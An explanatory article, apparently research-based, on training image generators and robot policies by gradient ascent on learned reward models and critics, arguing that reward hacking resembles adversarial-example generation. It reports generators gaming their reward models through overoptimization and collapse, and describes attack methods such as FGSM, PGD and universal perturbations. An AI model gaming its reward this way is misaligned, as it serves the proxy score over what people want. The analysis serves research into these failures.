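# Gradient ascent on learned reward models and critics as adversarial example generation

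## What does it mean to train a policy on the gradient of a reward model?

Many machine-learning systems produce outputs whose quality no formula captures, such as a picture people will find attractive, a walking gait, or a protein that binds its target. A common approach is to train one network, the evaluator, to score such outputs, and then to adjust a second network until its outputs score well. The second network is the policy, or the generator when it makes images or designs.

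The evaluator is itself a neural network, so its score can be differentiated. For any given image, one pass of backpropagation (the standard algorithm for computing derivatives through a network, layer by layer) gives the rate at which the score would change with each pixel. Ordinary training uses derivatives with respect to a network's weights, but here the evaluator's weights stay fixed and the derivative is with respect to its input, so it is called the input gradient. Propagating that gradient back to the generator's weights and updating them raises the scores of later images very quickly and with little compute. It also tends to go wrong quickly, with scores that keep climbing while the images turn repetitive or strange.

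### Reward models and critics

A reward model scores a finished output, usually by imitating human preferences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, describe a typical one for pictures. Annotators ranked between four and nine generated images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs of a better and a worse image. The network takes a prompt $c$ and an image $x$ and outputs a number $r(x,c)$. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

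$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_{\text{better}},c)-r(x_{\text{worse}},c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better image pulls ahead. On held-out prompts the finished network picked the image that people preferred 65% of the time. That sounds poor, but two annotators agreed with each other at about the same rate.

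Three other reward models are common in work on image generators, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used all three. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) was trained on annotators' choices between images from many generators. PickScore was trained on the choices of people using a web app to make pictures. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt.

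A critic, or Q-function, predicts reward that has not arrived yet. It belongs to reinforcement learning, where a policy acts over and over in some environment and each action brings an immediate reward and a new state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-function of a policy $\pi$ as

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],$$

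the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally a little below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off.

A critic is trained on logged experience rather than human judgements. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG, an algorithm that stores every state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer. It then fits the critic to the target $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus a discounted estimate of later rewards, where $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state $s'$. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplies that estimate. The critic is therefore trained partly on its own estimates, and an error about one state spreads to the targets for the states that lead to it.

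Neither kind of evaluator is reliable on inputs far from its training data. The preference loss above constrains only the differences between scores of images in the dataset. ImageReward's images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and pictures from ordinary use of an image generator, not from a generator trained to maximize ImageReward. The network still outputs a score for a picture unlike any of these, but that score isn't based on annotators' judgements of similar pictures. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) similarly point out in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that each critic update reduces the error on one small batch and guarantees nothing about errors elsewhere. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' predictions with the returns that policies actually earned, and found that the predictions were accurate on simple tasks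 and worse on hard ones.

An important difference is that a critic normally keeps learning while the policy trains, whereas a reward model usually stays frozen for the whole run. If the policy moves to an action whose value the critic overestimates, the lower-than-expected reward goes into the replay buffer, and training on it may correct the critic's mistake.

### The pathwise update

Let the policy be a function $x=f(z;\theta)$. Its weights are $\theta$, its output $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $z$ is whatever the policy starts from: random noise for an image generator, the current state for a robot. The aim is to maximize the average score

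$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[r(f(z;\theta))\big].$$

Suppose the weights have no influence on how $z$ is drawn. Then the derivative can move inside the average, and it is enough to work out a single $z$. A weight $\theta_j$ affects the score only through the output, so the chain rule adds up its effect through every coordinate of $x$:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta_j}=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

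The second factors, collected for all coordinates and all weights, form the Jacobian of $f$, a table with one row per output coordinate and one column per weight. The first factors form the input gradient $\nabla_x r$. Together they give

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x)\Big|_{x=f(z;\theta)}\right].$$

The pathwise gradient is the transposed Jacobian of the policy's output with respect to its parameters, multiplied by the evaluator's input gradient. Each training step averages this gradient over a batch of samples and moves the parameters a small distance in that direction.

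A generator with one adjustable weight, which adds the same amount to every pixel, shows what the Jacobian does. Its Jacobian is a single column of ones, so the update is the sum of the input gradient's entries. The generator can only brighten or darken its whole picture, and any finer pattern in the input gradient is lost. A generator with hundreds of thousands of adjustable weights can follow far more of that pattern.

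The formula contains only the slope of the score at the outputs the policy currently produces, not the score itself or the true quality. If we write the evaluator as $r=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is what people really prefer and $e$ is the evaluator's error, then the policy follows $\nabla r^*+\nabla e$. Training on comparisons reduces the error at the data points but does not directly control its slope, and a function can be steep even if its values are small everywhere.

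Sampling-based optimizers use the evaluator's scores but not its gradient. The classic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, draws outputs from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of the ones that scored well. Its update is an average of $r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $x$. Best-of-N is simpler, since it only generates $N$ outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. These methods can treat the evaluator as a black box, so it can even be ordinary software with no derivatives, but they get less information from each evaluation. For a 512 by 512 colour image, the input gradient gives a slope for each of 786,432 numbers, while a sampling method gets one score for the whole image. Clark and colleagues reported that using the gradient was more than 200 times faster for maximizing the LAION aesthetic score. Whether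 it also produces more hacking, or only produces it sooner, is a separate question.

### Image generators: DRaFT, ReFL and AlignProp

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in a series of steps, often 40 or 50. Every step uses the same network weights to estimate the noise that remains in the picture. The whole chain is a composition of differentiable functions, so it can be treated as a single $f(z;\theta)$, and the derivation above applies unchanged.

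The method of Clark and colleagues, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), runs as follows.

1. Draw a text prompt and an image of random noise.
2. Run the complete denoising chain, 50 steps in their experiments, and decode the result into a finished picture.
3. Score the picture with the reward model.
4. Backpropagate from the score to the pixels, which gives the input gradient, then through the decoder and the last $K$ denoising steps. Everything before those $K$ steps counts as a constant.
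5. Adjust the weights to raise the score, and start again with a new prompt and new noise.

The gradients grow explosively as $K$, the number of steps they pass back through, increases, and small values of $K$ trained better and faster than going back through all 50 steps. With $K=1$ the gradient passes through only the final step, but the generator still learns more than surface retouching because the same weights also run the earlier steps. Clark and colleagues had to apply the tuned weights for at least 10 to 20 steps before the pictures changed substantially. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished picture a couple of times, repeats the last step on each noisy copy, and sums the resulting gradients to get a steadier estimate.

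ReFL, the method in the ImageReward paper, came a few months earlier. It stops the chain at a random step among the last ten of 40 and uses the network's prediction of the clean image at that point. The reward model scores that prediction, and the gradient passes through that one step. Xu and colleagues also added the generator's original training loss to limit what they called rapid overfitting. They chose the step at random because training on the last step alone was very unstable in their experiments. But Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT with $K=1$, which trains on the last step alone, slightly outperformed their version of ReFL, so the instability probably came from the particular set-up.

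AlignProp instead tries to send the gradient further back. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) treat the denoising chain as a recurrent network and backpropagate through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50. Naive backpropagation through the full chain would need about a terabyte of GPU memory. They reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training about 800,000 add-on weights instead of the original 800 million, and by recomputing intermediate results when needed rather than storing them. They vary the number of steps because, with full backpropagation every time, the generator collapsed within two training epochs and drew the same image whatever the prompt.

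Although the three methods differ in $K$, in all of them the reward model's input gradient, evaluated at an image the generator has just made, sets the direction of the update.

### Controllers: the deterministic policy gradient

In robot control, a policy outputs an action, typically a set of joint torques. If there are only a few possible actions, an algorithm can score each one with the critic and take the best. This doesn't work when actions are continuous. Lillicrap and colleagues note that even with only three settings per joint, an arm with seven joints has 2,187 possible actions, and fine control needs many more settings.

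The alternative is to let a policy network $a=\mu(s;\theta)$ output the action directly and to improve it by climbing the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta\mu(s;\theta)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s;\theta)}\Big].$$

This is the pathwise gradient again, with the action in place of the image and the critic in place of the reward model. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014), by David Silver and colleagues, proved that the expression gives the gradient of the policy's real performance when the critic is the true Q-function. The true Q-function is unknown, so DDPG uses a learned network instead, and the guarantee no longer applies.

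At each step of DDPG, the policy acts with some random noise added for exploration, and the transition goes into the replay buffer. The algorithm then draws a batch of stored transitions, fits the critic to its targets on that batch, and uses the critic's input gradient to adjust the policy's weights slightly so that the critic's output rises.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed that this climbing makes the critic overestimate the policy's value, and they built a successor, TD3, to reduce the overestimation. TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the training targets. It also updates the policy less often, so that the critics' estimates can settle between updates. TD3's value estimates are more conservative, but the policy still climbs the input gradient of a single critic.

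The image methods and the control methods are more closely related than their separate literatures suggest. Clark and colleagues treated denoising as a control problem, in which each step is an action and the final score is the reward, and trained a critic to predict that score from partly denoised images. Gradient ascent on this critic worked better than backpropagation through the full denoising chain, but not better than the truncated versions of DRaFT.

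### Reward hacking, and the question it raises

In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) used ReFL to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. The score rose and the pictures became more attractive, but they also became more alike. Different prompts produced similar faces, and the same spots of light kept appearing in the backgrounds. The generator had learned to produce features that raise the reward model's score but do little to improve the picture.

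Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not. It often follows a period of real progress. Clark and colleagues saw their generators improve at first and only later collapse into producing near-identical, high-scoring images. The later stage of training, when the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, is called overoptimization.

The score rises both before and after overoptimization begins, so detecting the onset requires a reference evaluator, a separate measure of quality that the optimizer does not use, such as human judges, a simulator, a laboratory test or another model. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained a generator on HPSv2 and checked it with PickScore and ImageReward. They acknowledge that such a check works only if the models have different weaknesses. HPSv2 and PickScore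 are both fine-tuned versions of the same network, OpenCLIP-H, so a flaw inherited from it could raise both scores. A falling reference score is good evidence of hacking, but a rising one is weaker evidence that there is none.

A reward model learns from a finite dataset and, as *GARDO* (2025) puts it, is an imperfect proxy for what people prefer. Hardly anyone disputes that this makes reward hacking possible, but it does not explain why training can ruin a generator in only two epochs.

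Kim and Sim propose that reward hacking under this kind of training is a form of adversarial attack. An adversarial example is an input optimized to make a network's output wrong, usually by changing a normal input too slightly for people to notice. They argue that small changes to the pixels can likewise raise a reward model's score a great deal without improving quality, and that the input gradient points directly to those changes.

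There are competing explanations for reward hacking. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes it to applying the same reward gradient at successive denoising steps, regardless of what each step contributes to the image. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) reports that reward hacking has also occurred repeatedly in diffusion models trained by reinforcement learning, including with methods that use only reward scores. An explanation based entirely on the input gradient would struggle to account for this.

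Why does hacking so often come so fast under this training, and does it have the same cause as adversarial examples? The rival explanations predict different things. If Kim and Sim are right, smoothing the evaluator's score should slow the hacking, and an optimizer that uses only scores should find the same flaws more slowly or find different ones. If the cause is simply that the evaluator learned from too little data, enough optimization should end up exploiting much the same flaws, with or without the gradient.

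## Is this the same computation as making an adversarial example?

Kim and Sim claim that reward hacking is a form of adversarial attack. Part of this claim is mathematical and easy to check. An attack on a classifier and a training step for an image generator both start by computing the derivative of a fixed network's output with respect to its input. They then use that derivative differently, which affects how much of the research on attacks carries over to generator training.

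### Three procedures in one notation

Let $r(x)$ be the score a frozen network gives to an input $x$, and let $g(x)=\nabla_x r(x)$ be the input gradient. For a reward model, $r$ is the reward. For a classifier, $r$ is the log-probability of a class the attacker chooses, which is the negative of the usual training loss for that class.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes a normal input $x_0$ and makes one step:

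$$x'=x_0+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(g(x_0)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient. If the score were linear around $x_0$, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel would raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues instead increased the loss of the correct label, which lets the classifier settle on any wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions. The one above, which targets a chosen label, is the one that matches reward maximization.

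With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon=0.25$, the original version made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a photograph of a panda, a change of $\epsilon=0.007$, too small for people to see, made a classifier output "gibbon".

Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$. After each step it moves the result back into the set $B_\epsilon(x_0)$ of inputs that differ from $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$ in any pixel:

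$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x_0)}\Big(x^k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(g(x^k)\big)\Big).$$

Researchers usually run this attack from several random starting points. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that it has become the standard test for defences.

Feature visualization drops the original input. It starts from a blank or random image and climbs, often with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the squared size of the image:

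$$x^{k+1}=x^k+\eta\big(g(x^k)-2\lambda x^k\big).$$

The pathwise update sends the same gradient one stage further back, into the weights of the policy:

$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} g\big(f(z;\theta^k)\big)\right].$$

| Procedure | Starts from | Limit on the change | What it optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | a normal input | at most $\epsilon$ per pixel | one input, in one step |
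| Projected gradient descent | a normal input, often with noise added | at most $\epsilon$ per pixel | one input, in many steps |
| Feature visualization | a blank or random image | none, or a penalty | one input, in many steps |
| Pathwise policy update | the policy's current weights | usually none on the output itself | weights that all outputs share |

The other procedures are nearly special cases of the pathwise update. If the generator ignores its noise and has one weight per pixel, so that $f(z;\theta)=\theta$, its Jacobian is the identity matrix and the update becomes feature visualization without the penalty. If instead $f(z;\theta)=x_0+\theta$, and no entry of $\theta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the update becomes projected gradient descent without the sign function.

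A real generator has a less trivial Jacobian $J$. After a small weight update computed from a single sample, the image for that sample changes by about

$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,JJ^{\top}g.$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ strengthens the parts of the gradient that the generator can easily produce and weakens the rest, so the architecture affects which high-scoring images the generator moves towards. The predicted change in score is $g^\top\Delta x=\eta\,\lVert J^\top g\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the learned score doesn't go down for a small enough step. The update also changes every other image the generator makes, because they all depend on the same weights.

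In an attack, the size limit keeps the picture almost unchanged, so it must still show a panda and the classifier's new answer must be wrong. Kim and Sim's formal definition of an adversarial example includes a limit of this kind. Reward training normally has no such limit, because its purpose is to change the pictures. A higher reward after training might therefore reflect a better picture.

### What feature visualization produced

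Researchers used gradient ascent on inputs, without limiting the size of the change, long before anyone trained image generators on reward models. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) traces the idea to a 1989 paper on "back-driving" a trained network, which means changing the input while keeping the weights fixed. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent on images to find what activates individual neurons in a deep network.

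Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied Erhan's method to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and used the size penalty above. The resulting pictures contained recognizable parts of objects in the class, such as dog faces and fox ears, often repeated many times in one image. They maximized the raw class score rather than the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Maximizing the probability instead produced less clear pictures.

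Simonyan and colleagues did not report how confident the classifier was in these pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the experiment with small changes to find out. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and ran gradient ascent until the classifier gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Regularization made them easier to recognize but slightly lowered the confidence, which suggests that the highest-scoring images are unrealistic.

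Most of the confidence figures in that paper come from images made with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient ascent. Nguyen and colleagues mutated images at random and kept the ones the classifier scored highest, which requires no gradient.

- For handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, although the images looked nothing like digits.
- For ImageNet, mutating pixels independently gave a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but 45 classes still had an image at 99% or more.
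- Mutating a small program that draws regular patterns gave a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Fooling images therefore exist whether or not anyone uses a gradient to find them. The gap between 21.59% and 88.11% also shows how much the result depends on how an optimizer represents images, as the Jacobian also shows for a generator.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with the fooling images as an additional class. This is loosely similar to how a critic keeps learning from the actions its policy chooses. The digit classifier was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network seems to have learned the look of the drawing program, because it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with such a program into the new class. Further training may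 therefore repair an evaluator more or less well depending on how easily it can tell the exploits from ordinary data.

Fooling images still work on better classifiers. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) optimized a mosaic of coloured blocks against a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, until the model labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

Researchers who wanted legible pictures had to constrain the ascent. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert reported that plain ascent tends to produce noisy, high-frequency patterns, and they reviewed ways to reduce them. One is to penalize or blur fine detail. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes raise the score. The strongest methods use a model of what real images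 look like.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) is an example of this last approach. It searches over the input code $z$ of a separately trained image generator instead of over pixels, and the images it finds are much easier for people to interpret. The update is

$$z^{k+1}=z^k+\eta\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}g\big(f(z^k;\theta)\big),$$

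which has the same form as the pathwise update, except that $z$ moves and $\theta$ stays put. A method called DOODL does this with a diffusion model by optimizing the initial noise. When Clark and colleagues ran it for 20 steps per image, generation took about 60 times as long as normal. Training the weights avoids that cost, since the finished generator needs no further optimization.

But training the weights can also erode the knowledge of realistic images stored in them as the score rises. The 2016 method avoids this by keeping the generator fixed, so however long the search runs, it can return only images that the generator can produce. In reward training, a pretrained generator is probably a good regularizer at first and a worse one later, which would fit the pattern of early improvement followed by collapse.

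### Networks trained to attack

The closest match to reward-gradient training comes from research on attacks. Baluja and Fischer trained a neural network to turn any image into an adversarial example for a fixed classifier. If $x$ is the original image, $x'=f(x;\theta)$ the altered one, and $C$ the classifier, then the network minimizes

$$\beta\,L_2(x',x)+L_2\big(C(x'),\,\tilde y\big),$$

where $L_2$ measures distance and $\tilde y$ is the classifier's original output, modified so that the attacker's chosen class comes first. The classifier's weights never change, but the derivative of the second term passes back through them into the attack network. Apart from its name, this is a policy under pathwise training, with the original image in place of the noise $z$ and a penalty for straying too far from it. Baluja and Fischer even suggest training the attack network with REINFORCE, using the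 classifier "simply as a reward signal".

The penalty weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the original. On handwritten digits, cutting $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the success rate of one attack network from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits harder to read. Xu and colleagues keep the original training loss in ReFL for a similar purpose.

Training was also fast, as Baluja and Fischer ran only 6,400 steps with 20 images each against a strong ImageNet classifier, about a tenth of one pass through the dataset. Their best attack network made the classifier output the chosen class for 83% to 92% of new images, depending on the class. Another network, which adds a pattern to the original image, learned to add nearly the same ghostly soccer ball every time. Baluja and Fischer compared this result to DeepDream, a Google program that exaggerates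 whatever a network detects in a photograph, and saw a hint of a direct link between such visualizations and adversarial examples.

The soccer ball also resembles the collapse in reward training, where Prabhudesai and colleagues' generator produced the same image for every prompt. In both cases, the network learned an output that scores well for any input, and its output no longer depended on its input. But Baluja and Fischer's networks that redraw the whole image, instead of adding a pattern to it, changed each image differently, so the gradient alone doesn't cause the collapse.

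Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. Their network outputs a pattern, a fixed rule scales it down so that no pixel changes by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels, and the classifier receives the photograph with the pattern added. The classifier gave the chosen label to 89.1% of the altered photographs, averaged over ten target classes. Once trained, the network took 0.28 milliseconds per image and needed no further gradients.

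They also trained a network to produce a single pattern for all photographs. The pattern produced the chosen label 52.0% of the time on average, and it visibly resembled the target class. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trained a network for the same purpose, and its patterns fooled classifiers more often than those from earlier methods.

These universal patterns show that, at least for image classifiers, a single small change can exploit flaws across a large share of images. This matters for the comparison because an ordinary attack fits its changes to one image, whereas a generator has to raise its average score over thousands of prompts with one set of weights. If the evaluator's flaws differed too much from image to image, the generator could not exploit them with a shared change.

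How well an attack works on other networks varies a lot. One of Baluja and Fischer's attack networks succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it trained on, but on only 8% to 29% against four others. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a universal pattern to make the network VGG-16 misclassify photographs in any way. The pattern worked on 93.9% of photographs with VGG-16, 89.6% with the closely related VGG-19, and 52.2% with ResNet-152, which has a different design. If reward models behave similarly, PickScore could miss much of the hacking of HPSv2, because the two share a parent network.

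### A generator rewarded for the wrong animal

Clark and colleagues made the link explicit by using DRaFT as an attack. They prompted Stable Diffusion for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and replaced the preference model with ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. The reward was the log-probability of the class "cat", which is the $r$ of a targeted attack. They left the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

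The fine-tuned generator produced pictures of animals that mostly kept the shape of the animal in the prompt but had cat-like textures. Clark and colleagues attributed this to the known tendency of such classifiers to rely more on texture than on shape. They called the pictures diffusion adversarial examples.

Unlike the change to the panda, the added texture is easy to see and looks cat-like. The result resembles a feature visualization made through a generator more than invisible noise. We would expect this because the Jacobian of a network trained to draw animals makes fur much easier to produce than a precise pattern of single-pixel changes. Clark and colleagues showed only a few example pictures and gave no success rate, but the pictures do establish that reward-gradient training can exploit a frozen classifier without any change to the algorithm.

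### The same computation can also succeed

If $r$ exactly matched what people want, the pathwise update would produce a better policy. Because reward training shares its structure with adversarial attacks and feature visualization, it can fail in the same ways. Whether it does depends on the evaluator's errors and on which of those errors the policy can reach.

In the same paper, Clark and colleagues prompted the generator for a bowl of fruit and rewarded it for the scores that OWL-ViT, a pretrained object detector, gave to the query "strawberry". As training went on, the bowls filled with strawberries. The detector was frozen, like the cat classifier, and the gradient took the same route, but this time the easiest way to raise the score was to do what the experimenters wanted.

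Even a deliberate attack sometimes fails on a vulnerable classifier. Baluja and Fischer tried two networks that add a pattern to the image, and these succeeded on 0.0% and 0.2% of images when the target was "volcano". Three other designs, which redraw the whole image, succeeded on 87% to 91% of images with the same target.

Tian and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure occurs in planning, where an optimizer searches for actions that a learned model predicts will reach a goal. Their planners use only the model's scores, not its gradients, so the results concern optimization against a frozen network in general. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner and executed the plan after every round of search. Of the problems a planner had solved at some point, its final plan failed on between 0% and 68%, depending on the combination. With the model DINO-WM, one planner's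 final plan failed on 64 of 122 such problems in a task about getting past a wall and on none of 46 in a task about pushing a block. The search method was the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from the learned model and the task.

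## Why are high-dimensional outputs exploited so fast?

A pathwise update follows the evaluator's gradient, which combines the gradient of the true objective with the gradient of the evaluator's error. The share of each step that follows the error depends partly on how many numbers the output contains. A robot arm's action may consist of six joint torques, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image evaluators, contains 150,528 numbers. The evaluator can be slightly wrong about the effect of each number, and these small errors add up when an optimizer changes all the numbers at once.

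### Many small errors add up

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for a linear score, $r(x)=w^\top x$, on an input of $d$ numbers. Move every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,d,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$ however large the picture is, but the gain grows in proportion to $d$. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a big change in score. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are much stronger.

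Small changes to many inputs can fool even a linear model. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of normal digits. Shifting each of the 784 pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the classifier's loss raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read the altered digits.

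A toy evaluator shows what this does to a policy. Let

$$r(x)=x_0+0.01\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i,$$

where only $x_0$ affects real quality and the other $d$ terms are errors. A gradient step of size $\eta$ moves $x_0$ by $\eta$ and each error coordinate by $0.01\,\eta$. The true gain is $\eta$ and the false gain is $0.0001\,d\,\eta$, so the false share of the total is

$$\frac{0.0001\,d}{1+0.0001\,d}.$$

At $d=100$, about 1% of the gain is false. This rises to half at $d=10{,}000$ and 94% at $d=150{,}528$, even though each error slope is only a hundredth of the true one. A step that uses only the gradient's signs, like the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate by the same amount, so half of its gain is already false at $d=100$.

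True quality still rises at every step of this example, only slowly, so something is missing if the aim is to explain overoptimization. Suppose that moving an error coordinate by $\delta$ also lowers true quality by $h\delta^2/2$, and that the evaluator misses this cost entirely. By the time $x_0$ has risen by $t$, true quality has changed by

$$t-\frac{h\,d\,t^2}{20{,}000}.$$

This rises, peaks at $t=10{,}000/(hd)$, and then falls, while the evaluator's score climbs at a constant rate. At $d=150{,}528$ the peak comes after about 1/1,500 as much progress along the true direction as at $d=100$. The penalty term is invented, but it reproduces what Clark and colleagues saw in their image generators, which improved at first and then collapsed. It may also explain why the improvement can be so brief when the output is an image.

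### Why random search is slower

The gradient is the direction in which a linear score rises fastest, so any other step of the same length gains less. A random direction gains far less in high dimensions, since it is almost at right angles to the gradient. Measured as a fraction of the gradient's gain, the gain from a random direction is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best of $N$ random directions therefore gains about

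$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}$$

of what the gradient gains, as long as $d$ is much larger than $\ln N$. For a million samples at $d=150{,}528$ this is 1.4%. More samples hardly help, because $N$ enters only through its logarithm. Reaching half the gradient's gain would take more than $10^{8000}$ samples.

The approximation is very inaccurate in six dimensions. By exact calculation, the best of a thousand random directions typically achieves about 94% of the gradient's gain. The toy evaluator's false share at $d=6$ is only 0.06%. For a robot arm with six torques, this argument therefore predicts little false gain and little advantage from using the gradient.

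Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a matching result in *Robustness of classifiers*. To alter an image's label, a change in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that works, or roughly 400 times as long for ImageNet pictures. If the attacker can search for the best change within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor drops to $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is only ten when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions.

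The proof requires the boundary between classes to be nearly flat, and real classifiers' boundaries seem to be flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measured the factor on 1,000 images for each of four network-dataset pairs, including VGG-19 on ImageNet. Even with 1% of the dimensions, the average was within 10% of the prediction.

Random noise is a poor way to find an evaluator's errors for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate to 17.9%. A reward model that stays accurate under random noise may therefore still have errors that grow steeply in some directions.

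In the toy example, random search raises the score more slowly than gradient ascent, but on average the same share of the gain, 94%, is false. This is because selecting random directions by score favours only their component along the gradient. Practical sampling methods draw outputs from the policy instead of picking random directions in pixel space, so this calculation doesn't show how they compare with gradient ascent.

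### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula holds the average weight $m$ fixed as $d$ grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) points out that this is unrealistic. Engineers normally initialize a neuron with $d$ inputs using weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, because otherwise its output would grow too large in large networks. The sum of absolute weights then grows like $d\cdot 1/\sqrt{d}=\sqrt{d}$. The paper proves that the input gradients of freshly initialized feedforward networks follow this rule, almost regardless of architecture. The false gain from a fixed change per pixel should thus grow like $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d$.

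The toy example should survive this correction, because the true slope should shrink along with the error slopes. If only the error slopes shrank as $1/\sqrt{d}$, their squares would add up to the same total at every $d$, and the false share of a gradient step would stop growing. But improving the lighting by the same amount per pixel is a move $\sqrt{d}$ times as long in a picture with $d$ times as many pixels, and it improves the larger picture no more than the smaller one. The true slope per unit of length therefore also falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its ratio to any single error slope stays the same while the number of error slopes grows, as the toy example assumes. This reasoning applies to improvements spread over the whole picture, and less to a detail such as a badly drawn hand.

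The theorem covers networks at initialization, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran experiments on trained ones. They enlarged the 32 by 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. Copying adds no information, and accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of absolute gradient entries grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and the networks became easier to attack. Strong adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, although accuracy began to fall at about that point. Extra dimensions therefore create an opportunity for errors, but how steep those errors are depends on training.

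They also found that the gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened during training. They suspect that networks' gradients return to what they were at initialization away from the training points. If so, the problem is unusually bad for a policy, because its outputs are new to the reward model by construction.

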